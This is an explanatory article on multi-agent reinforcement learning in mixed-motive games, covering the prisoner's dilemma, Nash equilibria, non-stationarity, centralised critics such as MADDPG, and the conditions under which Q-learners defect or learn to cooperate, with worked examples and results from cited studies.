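# Why agents trained together in mixed-motive settings behave unpredictably

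## Games of mixed motives and agents that learn from reward

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and comes to favour the actions that earned more. In a mixed-motive game, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives the example of self-driving cars in traffic. All the cars gain if nobody crashes, but each car's reward also favours a short journey for itself. Similarly, traders in an electronic market have to agree on a price before anyone can profit, but each does better if the price is in its own favour.

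It is hard to predict how a group of agents will behave after learning together in such a game, partly because of how the agents learn and partly because of the game's structure.

### Learning from reward

With a single agent the process is fairly simple. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action; the environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions from what it has observed, and game theorists call the same thing a strategy. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training consists of adjusting the network's parameters. One complete run from a starting state to an end is an episode, and the rewards of an episode add up to the return. Because some tasks never end, researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

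return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A discount factor γ of 0.95 can be read in two equivalent ways: each step of delay reduces the weight of a reward by 5%, or the whole interaction has a 5% chance of ending after every step. γ is part of the problem, not a setting of the learning algorithm, so changing it can change which behavior is optimal. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with a toy Mars rover that can either drive down a steep slope, with even odds of reaching the base (+10) or smashing (−10), or take a slower, safer route. The slower route is optimal at γ = 0.95, but the steep slope is optimal at γ = 0.5.

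Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. After every step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket holds the difference between the new evidence of the action's value (the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′) and the agent's previous estimate. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one so that it can discover better actions. A second family of algorithms, policy-gradient methods, adjusts the policy's parameters directly in the direction that raises expected return.

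Chance enters through exploratory actions, random events in the environment, and the initial parameters of a neural network. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices. Running the same experiment with a new seed changes them.

When a single agent learns in an unchanging environment, chance often has little effect on the final result. Albrecht and colleagues trained the rover with a hundred different seeds, and both algorithms they compared learned the optimal policy. In small problems with a finite table of estimates, Q-learning provably converges to the optimal values if it keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule. Several policies may tie for best, but the best attainable value is unique and doesn't change while the agent learns. Neither property is guaranteed when other agents are learning too.

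### The Markov game

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It consists of:

- a set of agents, numbered 1 to n;
- a set of states, with a probability for each of being the starting state;
- a set of actions for each agent, where one action from every agent together makes a joint action;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the joint action;
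- a separate reward function for each agent, which also depends on the state and the joint action;
- a discount factor.

All agents act at the same moment, the state changes, each agent receives its own reward, and the cycle repeats. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and joint action, whatever came before. For prediction, it matters that both the next state and every agent's reward depend on the joint action, of which each agent controls only its own part. Its co-players control the rest. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses "co-players" for the other agents in cooperative and mixed-motive games and keeps "opponents" for games of pure conflict.

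In a plain Markov game, every agent sees the full state. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) lists Go and backgammon as examples, and poker, StarCraft and Diplomacy as games that hide part of the state. Modeling hidden information requires an observation function, which determines what each agent perceives. Each agent's policy then has to use the history of its own observations, because a single observation is rarely enough. Partial observation is the usual case in mixed-motive research, as Du and colleagues note, and it can hide the other agents' actions as well as the environment. In a market, for instance, every trader may see the prices but not one another's orders. Learning agents normally do not know one another's reward functions either.

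### From pure conflict to common interest

The reward functions determine whether agents are rivals, teammates or something in between. Zero-sum games such as chess, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, are at one end of the scale. Common-interest games, in which all agents receive the same reward, are at the other. Mixed-motive games fall between these, and a small change in the rewards can move a game along the scale. Albrecht and colleagues use a grid world in which robots collect items, some of which take two or more robots to lift. The robots are a team if they all score whenever anyone collects an item, but if only the collectors score, they compete for the items one robot can lift and still need each other for the rest.

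Common-interest games and two-player zero-sum games have a clear standard of success that mixed-motive games lack. In a common-interest game, the best joint behaviour maximises the shared return. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player can choose a strategy that does best against the worst-case opponent, and when both do so, each player's expected return is the same whichever such strategies they choose. In a mixed-motive game, there is no single quantity for all the players to maximise. An outside observer could add up their rewards, but an agent that learns only from its own reward has no reason to maximise the total.

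Most test environments are nevertheless either purely cooperative or purely competitive. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) points out that mixed-motive games have been covered less systematically, although they include supply chains, joint ventures and open-source coalitions. It treats the balance between cooperation and competition as a continuous quantity, which is useful but leaves out many structural differences between games. Even with only two players and two actions each, Albrecht and colleagues count 78 structurally distinct games, based on how the players rank the outcomes.

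### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff, and the second is player 2's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
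| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection is therefore always better for the individual player, yet two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. A social dilemma is a game like this, in which each player gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate.

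Repetition changes the problem, because a policy can now respond to what happened in earlier rounds. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the co-player's previous move. Always-defect ignores the history. With γ = 0.9, which one can read as a 10% chance that each round is the last, the two policies earn the following discounted returns:

| Policy | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect |
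|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always-defect | 14 | 10 |

An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Whether this is worse than cooperating depends on the discount factor γ. Steady cooperation is a best response to tit-for-tat when γ is at least 2/3; below that, alternating between defection and cooperation earns more. It also matters that the players don't know when the game will end. In a known final round, defection earns more because the other player has no later round in which to retaliate, and the same reasoning then applies to the round before it.

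### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A best response is a policy that earns an agent the most against given co-players. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) writes it as

BRᵢ(π₋ᵢ) = arg max over πᵢ of Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

where πᵢ is the policy of agent i, π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all its co-players, and Uᵢ is agent i's expected discounted return. The result is a set, since several policies may do equally well. Against always-defect the best response is to defect in every round. Against tit-for-tat at γ = 0.9 it is to keep cooperating, and many policies do that, tit-for-tat itself among them. So there is no best policy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma as such, only a best policy against somebody.

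Policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the others, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise. To check a candidate, one computes each agent's best response while holding the other policies fixed, and sees whether it earns more than the agent's current policy.

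In an equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own policy, but the outcome can still be poor. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has a single equilibrium, mutual defection, though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. The repeated game has many equilibria. At γ = 0.9, they include a pair of tit-for-tat players, who each earn a return of 30, and a pair of players who always defect, who each earn 10.

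Equilibria can also change abruptly as a game moves from conflict to common interest, as *Coopetition-Gym v1* notes in general terms and the one-shot payoffs show. Suppose each player's reward is its own payoff plus w times the other's. At w = −1 the game is zero-sum, at w = 0 it is the ordinary dilemma, and at w = 1 the players have identical interests. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium until w reaches 1/4. Between 1/4 and 2/3, if players do not randomise, one player cooperates and the other defects in each equilibrium. Above 2/3, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

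### Who learns with whom

Equilibrium theory describes the policies agents might settle on, but not how they learn them. The simplest method is independent learning, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own observations, actions and rewards. It treats its co-players as part of the environment, even though this environment changes as the co-players learn (the problem of non-stationarity). A central controller that chose everyone's actions would avoid this problem, but it would need a single reward to maximise, and Albrecht and colleagues warn that in a mixed-motive game there may be no way of combining the agents' rewards that leads to equilibrium policies. Rival traders would also be unlikely to let a shared controller make their decisions.

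In self-play, an agent trains or is tested against copies or recent versions of itself. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon reached champion level at backgammon through self-play in the 1990s. Some researchers use the term more loosely for any training in which all agents run the same learning algorithm, even if their policies differ.

Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs, or from different developers. Each agent has formed habits with its own training partners, and the two have had no chance to adapt to each other. Du and colleagues treat this as one of the main challenges of the field, and a harder one where motives are mixed. Strangers on the same team share a goal, but strangers in a mixed-motive game may not, so an agent has to reciprocate with those that cooperate without letting the others exploit it.

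### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

"Unpredictable" can mean three different things here, and evidence of one is not evidence of another. None of them is just choosing moves at random. Nobody can reliably predict the next move of a player that picks rock, paper or scissors with equal probability, but its behaviour as a whole is completely known.

The first meaning is variation between seeds, where runs that differ only in the seed produce different results. For example, twenty pairs of agents might learn the repeated prisoner's dilemma under identical settings, with ten pairs ending up cooperating and ten defecting. An observer could not have predicted from the settings which pairs would cooperate. The usual graph, which shows an average over seeds with a shaded band for the spread, can badly obscure this split. In this example, the average payoff would be 2 per round, although no pair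 earned that amount.

Behaviour can also drift during training, so a description of the agents may hold only for the point when training stopped. Reward curves do not reliably show this drift. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, two agents may cycle through the three moves indefinitely while their average reward stays near zero. Albrecht and colleagues caution more generally that returns can level off even when the policies have not converged to any solution of the game.

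In the remaining sense of unpredictability, an agent's behaviour depends on its co-players, so it can change when the agent meets new ones, even if the agent has stopped learning. Tit-for-tat always cooperates with a copy of itself but defects from the second round onwards against always-defect, though its rule stays the same. This is easy to foresee because the rule is so simple. A neural network is harder to predict, and its training may never have included anything like a new co-player's behaviour. Co-players also shape what an agent learns. In the experiments of *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents trained in a mixed pool learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whereas agents trained against one fixed type of adaptive partner learned to extort it, meaning they played so that the partner's best reply favoured them.

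Each kind of unpredictability can occur without the others. Every run might settle quickly, but on different outcomes. Every seed might lead into the same endless cycle. Or all runs might settle on cooperation, but with conventions so specific to each run that agents from different runs cannot work together. Each kind therefore needs a different test. Running more seeds tests for variation between runs, and training for longer tests for drift. To test for dependence on co-players, researchers can freeze the finished policies and pair them with agents they never trained with.

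## How each agent's learning changes the task the others face

An agent that learns from reward uses past rewards as evidence about future ones. When its co-players are also learning, this evidence goes out of date, because the rewards depended on policies that the co-players have since changed. This problem, called non-stationarity, arises in every game with several learners and is one reason behaviour can keep drifting during training.

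### How a correct estimate becomes wrong

Suppose two delivery robots, A and B, repeatedly meet at a passage wide enough for only one. Each robot either goes or waits. If one goes and the other waits, the one that goes earns 3 and the one that waits earns 1. If both wait, they earn nothing, and if both go, they collide and lose 10 each. The motives are mixed because both robots lose from a collision, but each earns more by going first.

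Both robots start out cautious and wait in 90% of their meetings. For A, going is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7 on average, and waiting is worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Once A has estimated these values correctly, it goes more often, which is the right response to a cautious partner. But B has made the same estimates and also goes more often. When each robot waits only half the time, going is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 10 = −3.5, and waiting is worth 0.5.

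A still estimates 1.7 for going and 0.1 for waiting. With a learning rate of 0.1, each further attempt to go moves the estimate for going, on average, a tenth of the way towards the new value: to 1.18, 0.71, 0.29 and then −0.09. So A needs about four more attempts before waiting looks better, and B is revising its own estimates in the meantime. If both robots back off together, going becomes attractive again. If one backs off first, the other learns that going is safe, and the same robot may end up always yielding.

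Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula for a team with one shared reward. With a separate reward for each agent, the value of action aᵢ to agent i is

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) [rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) max Qᵢ(s′, aᵢ′)]

The outer sum runs over everything the co-players might do, and the inner sum runs over the possible next states. The reward rᵢ and the transition probabilities P are fixed by the game, but the co-players' policies π₋ᵢ change as those agents learn, so Qᵢ changes too.

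The proof that Q-learning converges assumes that an action in a given state always has the same distribution of rewards and next states. Learning co-players break this assumption. *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues, 2018) adds that the goal itself becomes less clear, because each agent's policy alters the problem the others are trying to solve. Foerster and colleagues note that independent Q-learning often works well in practice, even without the convergence guarantee. Non-stationarity may sometimes even help. Du and colleagues cite an argument that, under certain conditions, a growing population pushes agents to explore instead of staying with a mediocre policy.

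### Old experience as misleading evidence

Deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, makes the problem worse. It stores past steps in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, which stabilizes training and lets the network learn more from each step. With several learners, the memory fills up with steps recorded while the other agents followed policies they have since abandoned. Robot A, for example, would keep training on its easy successes from when B was cautious.

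Foerster and colleagues tested two remedies in small StarCraft battles, with three or five units per side and a separate learning agent for each unit on one side. The first remedy weights each stored step by the probability of the co-players' actions under their current policies, divided by the probability when the step was stored. In the passage game, an old success would count 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 times and an old collision 0.5/0.1 = 5 times. Large weights make learning erratic, so Foerster and colleagues capped them at 2. The second remedy, a "fingerprint", adds the training iteration and the current random exploration rate to the agent's input so that the network can distinguish old steps from new ones.

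Fingerprints greatly improved the performance of networks that had no memory of earlier observations, while weighting helped only slightly. Networks with such a memory gained less, and neither method helped them in the three-unit battles. These networks could already infer the stage of training from the episode itself, because early episodes contained many random-looking moves. Plain replay still beat no replay in every case, despite its outdated steps. These agents shared one reward, however, so none of them could gain by exploiting the others.

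*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) classifies other algorithms by how they handle the problem. A simple option is to forget earlier play. Srinivasan and colleagues put their own poker algorithms in this category because the algorithms learn mainly from current play.

### MADDPG: a critic with everyone's actions

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known response, an algorithm called MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient). Like other actor-critic methods, it trains an actor network and a critic network for each agent. The actor is the agent's policy. The critic estimates the return and determines the direction of the actor's updates.

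In independent learning, an agent's policy and critic both use only that agent's own observations and actions. In MADDPG, the critic also receives every other agent's observations and actions, while the policy still receives only its own agent's observations. The agents need their critics only during training, and afterwards each acts on its policy alone. This arrangement is called centralised training with decentralised execution.

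For a policy πᵢ that chooses actions at random with learned probabilities, the gradient is

∇θᵢ J = E[∇θᵢ log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) · Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N)]

J is agent i's expected return, θᵢ are the parameters of its policy, and oᵢ is its own observation. The first factor is the direction to move the parameters to make action aᵢ more likely. The critic's value Qᵢ, which depends on all N agents' actions and the joint information x, scales that step. In the simplest case, x consists of all the agents' observations.

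MADDPG itself uses deterministic policies μᵢ, which return one action for each observation, and actions that vary continuously, such as a steering angle. The gradient becomes

∇θᵢ J = E[∇θᵢ μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∇aᵢ Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N)], with aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ)

Here the critic shows how agent i's return would change if it adjusted its own action slightly while the co-players' actions stayed the same. The critic itself trains towards the target

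y = rᵢ + γQᵢ′(x′, a₁′, …, a_N′)

in which the next actions come from slowly updated copies of all the agents' policies. Each agent has its own critic, so the agents' rewards may conflict. If the agents do not know one another's policies, they can learn approximations from observed actions. In one cooperative task this worked as well as using the true policies.

Lowe and colleagues' main argument for this design is that the probabilities of the next state don't depend on anyone's policy once all the actions are known. In the passage game, a central critic for A would store 3 for going while B waits and −10 for going while B goes, and neither value changes when B changes its policy. In longer games this solves only part of the problem, because the target y is calculated using the co-players' next actions, which do depend on their current policies.

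### How rarely a sampled gradient helps

Lowe and colleagues also argue that ordinary policy gradients become less informative as the number of agents grows. In their example, N agents each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the team receives a reward of 1 if everyone chooses 1 and 0 otherwise. The size of a gradient step is proportional to the reward, so a sample without reward produces no step. The probability of a step in the right direction is therefore 0.5ᴺ, which is 25% for two agents, 3% for five and 0.1% for ten.

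The other samples don't point the wrong way. They are just empty. The variance of the gradient actually falls as agents join, but the signal falls faster: the ratio of the average gradient to its standard deviation drops from 0.58 with two agents to 0.03 with ten. (The paper states the result for a team that earns 1 whenever all the actions match, but the proof uses the reward for all choosing 1. If all choosing 0 paid as well, the two pulls would cancel at the starting point and the true gradient would be zero.)

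This example shows how hard it is for many agents to succeed together by chance, but it doesn't show that a central critic solves the problem. The game lasts one step, so a perfect central critic's estimate would equal the reward, and the gradient formula for stochastic policies would produce the same uninformative updates.

### The 2017 experiments

Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG in a simple two-dimensional world, mainly against DDPG, its independent counterpart. In one cooperative task, a listener had to reach one of three coloured landmarks, but only the speaker, which could not move, knew which one. After 25,000 episodes, MADDPG listeners reached the target in 84.0% of episodes, compared with 32.0% for DDPG and between 13.6% and 24.8% for four other standard algorithms. The independently trained listeners typically ignored the speaker and moved to the middle of the landmarks, probably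 because the speaker lost reward even for a correct message if the listener went the wrong way.

In the physical deception task, a team had to reach a target landmark without revealing to an adversary which landmark it was. With two team members and two landmarks, the success rates were as follows:

| Team trained with | Adversary trained with | Team success | Adversary success |
|---|---|---|---|
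| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4% | 39.2% |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2% | 16.4% |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9% | 59.0% |
| DDPG | DDPG | 74.7% | 38.6% |

The predator-prey results were similar. MADDPG predators touched DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators touched MADDPG prey 10.3 times. In a task with secret messages and an eavesdropper, rewards rose and fell as the two sides adapted to each other. Such swings can also take the form of lasting cycles.

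The central critic clearly helped in these tasks. But none of them is a social dilemma, because each involves either a team with a common goal or a team against adversaries.

The paper's other proposal addresses policies that work only against the competitors they trained with. Each agent learns an ensemble of two or three sub-policies and picks one at random for each episode, so its co-players have to cope with several behaviours. In physical deception, an adversary with an ensemble occupied the goal for 5.55 frames on average against a single-policy team, compared with 4.25 for an adversary with one policy. Against a team that also used ensembles, it averaged only 4.44. The benefit was smaller in a keep-away game, where the adversary's average rose from 7.94 to 8.35. Later methods take training against a mixture of policies much further.

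### What the central critic does to noise

Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) proved in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, for teams with a shared reward, central and independent critics give the same policy gradient on average once they have converged, and that the gradient from the central critic is at least as noisy as the gradient from independent critics. Lowe and colleagues had expected a central critic to make gradients less noisy, since it removes the uncertainty about what the other agents did.

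For example, in the passage game, when B waits half the time, a converged independent critic values A's decision to go at −3.5 every time. A central critic values it at either 3 or −10, depending on what B did. The average is the same, but the central critic passes on to A's policy updates the variation that the independent critic had averaged out.

The proof assumes fully trained critics, which Lyu and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. During training, policies change before the critics catch up, and a central critic then has steadier targets to learn from. Its estimates are therefore usually less out of date, but the policy updates are noisier.

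A central critic does not necessarily help a team coordinate. In the Climb Game, two agents receive a reward of 11 if both choose action 1, but −30 if one chooses action 1 and the other action 2. Against a partner that chooses at random, action 1 averages −6.3 and action 3 averages 3.7. Lyu and colleagues trained agents 50 times with a central critic and 50 times without one, and under both methods the agents ended up choosing action 3 together, for a reward of 5. A single controller that chose both actions always found the reward of 11. A central critic can learn that this reward is available, but each policy still has to choose its own action without controlling the other agent's.

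*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to critics that receive the true state of the environment instead of the agents' histories. These critics can push policies in the wrong direction when agents see only part of the state. On most of the paper's benchmarks, however, the different critics performed about equally well.

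### Central and independent training today

MADDPG is no longer widely used, according to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), but many later algorithms have adopted its central critic. Researchers now often compare two versions of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how much one update can change a policy. The critic uses local observations in independent PPO and information from all the agents in multi-agent PPO (MAPPO).

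Recent comparisons have no consistent winner. *TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) trained teams in simulated battles against scripted enemies. Independent PPO and MAPPO both did well in most of the eight scenarios, but independent PPO did better than MAPPO in three of them. MAPPO's central critic estimated values much more accurately when enemies started out hidden or beyond the agents' view, but it had little or no advantage where local observations were enough. When the trained teams fought one another instead, MAPPO had the best average result.

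The structure of the task also matters. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) compared decentralised agents maintaining a four-component system with a nearly optimal central planner. When the system needed all four components, the agents did only 0.3% worse than the planner on average. When any one component was enough, they did 10.3% worse, probably because the value of repairing one component then depends heavily on what the other agents repair. The best method in that case used a central critic and still did 6.3% worse.

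Both of those studies are about teams with a shared goal. Evidence from games with competition is more limited. *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026) reports that MAPPO learned faster and kept higher returns than independent learners in a board game that mixes cooperation with competition. But a central critic needs all the agents' observations, which rivals may not agree to share. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), which models a carbon market, points out that independent PPO is closer to a real market in this respect, because competitors do not share information.

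Small experimental choices can also change the result. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) compares independent Q-learning with a version that keeps one table for the team's joint actions. Its conclusions depend on how much of the game the agents explored, and even the rule for choosing between equally valued actions can determine which method performs better.

### Incentives stay the same

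Even a perfect central critic would not remove the conflict in a mixed-motive game. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player's critic would learn the four payoffs exactly, but defection would still have the higher value against either move. The gradient would therefore push both players towards defection, and better estimates would only make it do so more reliably.

In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that agents trained on a common reward got higher returns than agents trained on their own individual rewards in all nine games they tested. In one of these games, Clean Up, agents earn rewards by collecting apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Independent PPO agents that each learned from their own reward had an average return of 0, while agents trained with the same algorithm on one common reward averaged 970.

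MAPPO also did well in Clean Up, but its training was less stable, and in two other games it did worse than independent PPO with a common reward. Guo and colleagues suggest that the central critic itself encourages cooperative behaviour, but the independent PPO runs are better evidence about incentives because only the reward differs between them. A common reward removes the conflict of interest between the agents. Such a reward is easy to arrange in a simulation but much harder among agents that work for rival firms.

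## Why self-interested learners often end in defection, and when they cooperate

Self-interested learners have a strong incentive to defect in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile, but only with a co-player that rewards it. Even so, simple learning programs have ended up cooperating in some experiments. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly with pricing algorithms, whose cooperation means higher prices for buyers.

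### The gradient towards defection

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p and its co-player with probability q. With the same payoffs as before (5, 3, 1 and 0), the agent's expected payoff in one round is

U = 3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 4q − p − pq

A policy-gradient learner changes p in the direction that raises U, and the slope of U in p is

∂U/∂p = −(1 + q)

The slope is negative for every q, so the agent always gains by cooperating less. The incentive to defect grows as the co-player cooperates more, and the slope is steepest, at −2, when the co-player always cooperates.

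For example, suppose both agents start at p = q = 0.5 and change their probabilities by 0.1 times the slope at each update. Each agent's probability of cooperating falls to 0.35, 0.22 and 0.09, then reaches zero at the fourth update, while its expected payoff falls from 2.25 to 1. Each agent's own changes raise its payoff a little, but the co-player's changes lower it more, because the slope of U in q is 4 − p. An independent learner's gradient leaves out the effect of the learner's changes on the co-player's payoff. If both agents learned from the sum of their payoffs, the slope in p would be 3 − 2q, which is always positive, and both would learn to cooperate.

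A neural network usually computes p by passing its output through an S-shaped function, which multiplies the slope by p(1 − p). This slows learning when p is close to 0 or 1 but doesn't change its direction.

### When reciprocity pays

In the repeated game, the threshold of γ = 2/3 for cooperating with tit-for-tat comes from comparing steady cooperation with alternating between defection and cooperation. Steady cooperation has a discounted return of 3/(1 − γ). Alternating earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a discounted return of 5/(1 − γ²). Cooperation is at least as good when 3(1 + γ) ≥ 5, which means γ ≥ 2/3. It is at least as good as permanent defection when γ ≥ 1/2, so the alternating strategy sets the threshold.

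Most co-players reciprocate less strictly than tit-for-tat. If a co-player cooperates with probability c after the agent has cooperated and with probability d after it has defected, steady cooperation is a best response when

3γ(c − d) ≥ 1 + c

The right-hand side is the payoff an agent immediately gives up by cooperating. The left-hand side is the benefit one round later. Cooperating raises the probability that the co-player cooperates by c − d, and the co-player's cooperation adds 3 to the payoff of an agent that is also cooperating. With c = 1 and d = 0, this again gives the threshold of 2/3. At γ = 0.9, steady cooperation is the best response to a co-player that always rewards cooperation only if that co-player forgives at most about 26% of defections.

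A randomly initialised co-player doesn't reciprocate systematically, so c − d is close to zero. Cooperating with it lowers the agent's payoff in every round and brings no later benefit, however much the agent values the future. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) show in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that, for Q-learners that remember one round, always defecting is the only stable solution under uniformly random play. This is an obstacle for two new learners, because each would have to start reciprocating before the other had a reason to cooperate, and meanwhile both are learning that defection gives a higher payoff.

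### Early experiments with two learners

In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) tested this with a variety of Q-learning agents. All the agents that played against a fixed tit-for-tat strategy learned to play optimally, but all those that played against another Q-learner had difficulties. Sandholm and Crites attributed these difficulties to the other learner, which kept changing and had no built-in policy for encouraging cooperation.

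The agents differed in how many past rounds they could see, whether they stored values in a table or a recurrent neural network, and how long they explored. Those that saw more rounds, used tables and explored longer did best. The result with tit-for-tat shows that the algorithm could learn to cooperate when the co-player already reciprocated.

Later researchers designed algorithms to overcome the problem. In *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, Crandall and Goodrich (2011) looked for algorithms that could guarantee a minimum payoff, coordinate when interests agreed and compromise when they conflicted. They listed plain Q-learning as failing at all three. Their own algorithm, M-Qubed, combines ordinary best-response learning with an optimistic bias, which encourages attempts at profitable compromises, and a cautious bias, which limits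 losses when those attempts fail. When M-Qubed played two-player games against a copy of itself, its average payoffs approached those of the Nash bargaining solution, a standard definition of a fair and efficient compromise.

The way neural-network agents explore still causes problems. Pedersen and Crandall (2026), in *REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems*, compared two training schedules for agents that choose among ready-made strategies. The usual schedule, which mixes occasional random choices into ordinary play, often produced short-sighted agents. Once an agent favoured one strategy, it kept reinforcing that strategy in itself and in the other agents. Under the alternative schedule, an agent first chooses entirely at random, then trains on the results, and only then acts on what it has learned. Agents trained this way were better both at cooperating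 with cooperative partners and at protecting themselves against uncooperative ones.

### How Q-learners can reach cooperation

Despite these difficulties, two plain Q-learners sometimes learn to cooperate without any special design. Bertrand and colleagues proved this for a restricted case. Both players are copies that share one table of values, and each sees only what happened in the previous round. If exploration is rare, three symmetric policies can be stable:

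| Previous round | Always defect | Grim trigger | Pavlov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Both defected | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Only one cooperated | Defect | Defect | Defect |

Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, recovers from mistakes. If one of two Pavlov players defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Two grim-trigger players keep defecting until both happen to cooperate in the same round.

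The table omits tit-for-tat because players would gain by deviating from it whether γ is above or below the threshold of 2/3. After a single slip, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting. If γ is above 2/3, the player whose turn it is to retaliate would earn more by forgiving, and if γ is below 2/3, cooperation isn't a best response to begin with.

Pavlov is stable only if the discount factor is large enough:

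γ > (temptation − reward) / (reward − punishment)

The temptation is the payoff for defecting alone, the reward is the payoff for mutual cooperation, and the punishment is the payoff for mutual defection. A defector immediately gains the temptation minus the reward (the numerator) and one round later loses the reward minus the punishment (the denominator). With the standard payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 2/2 = 1, so no discount factor below 1 is large enough and the proof does not apply. With a temptation of 4 instead of 5, γ only has to exceed 1/2.

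The starting values matter as well. Suppose the temptation is 4, γ is 0.6, and the shared table begins with these values:

| Previous round | Value of defecting | Value of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 4 | 3.5 |
| Both cooperated | 6 | 5 |

Both copies defect at first because defecting has the higher value in each row. They earn 1 per round, so the value of defecting after mutual defection falls towards 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. When it drops below 3.5, both copies try cooperating.

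The copies still defect after mutual cooperation, so they now alternate between earning 3 and 1. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation therefore falls towards about 4.4. Once it drops below 5, the copies keep cooperating, and the value of cooperating rises towards 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5.

The values the agents assign to cooperating before they try it therefore have to be optimistic, meaning higher than what they earn while defecting. If the value of cooperating after mutual defection had started below 2.5, the agents would never have cooperated unless they explored. If the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation had started below 4.4, they would have kept alternating between cooperating and defecting.

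The copies also share a table, so both switch actions in the same round. Apart from exploratory moves, each therefore compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and never learns what it would earn by exploiting a cooperator. Bertrand and colleagues name this self-play assumption as the main limitation of their proof.

With some exploration, the result holds with high probability if the learning and exploration rates are small enough. Bertrand and colleagues ran the algorithm 100 times for each combination of settings, in a game with a strong incentive to cooperate, and found no cooperation at an exploration rate of 0.2. They also trained a small neural network first against a random player, which taught it to always defect, and then against itself. It learned the Pavlov strategy after roughly 6,000 iterations.

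Two separate learners can also learn Pavlov, but less reliably. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) studied pairs in which each learner kept its own table of values, initialized at random. They used a close relative of Q-learning and a game with a moderate temptation to defect. When they removed the randomness from the learning process, at most 40–50% of starting points led to Pavlov, even with small learning and exploration rates. With the randomness restored, the share rose above 80%.

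They suggest this happens because chance events knock the agents out of the other two policies more easily than out of Pavlov. If so, randomness made the final outcome more predictable in this game. But ordinary step-by-step learning took about a million steps to reach that outcome. Averaging experience over large batches cut that to about a hundred thousand.

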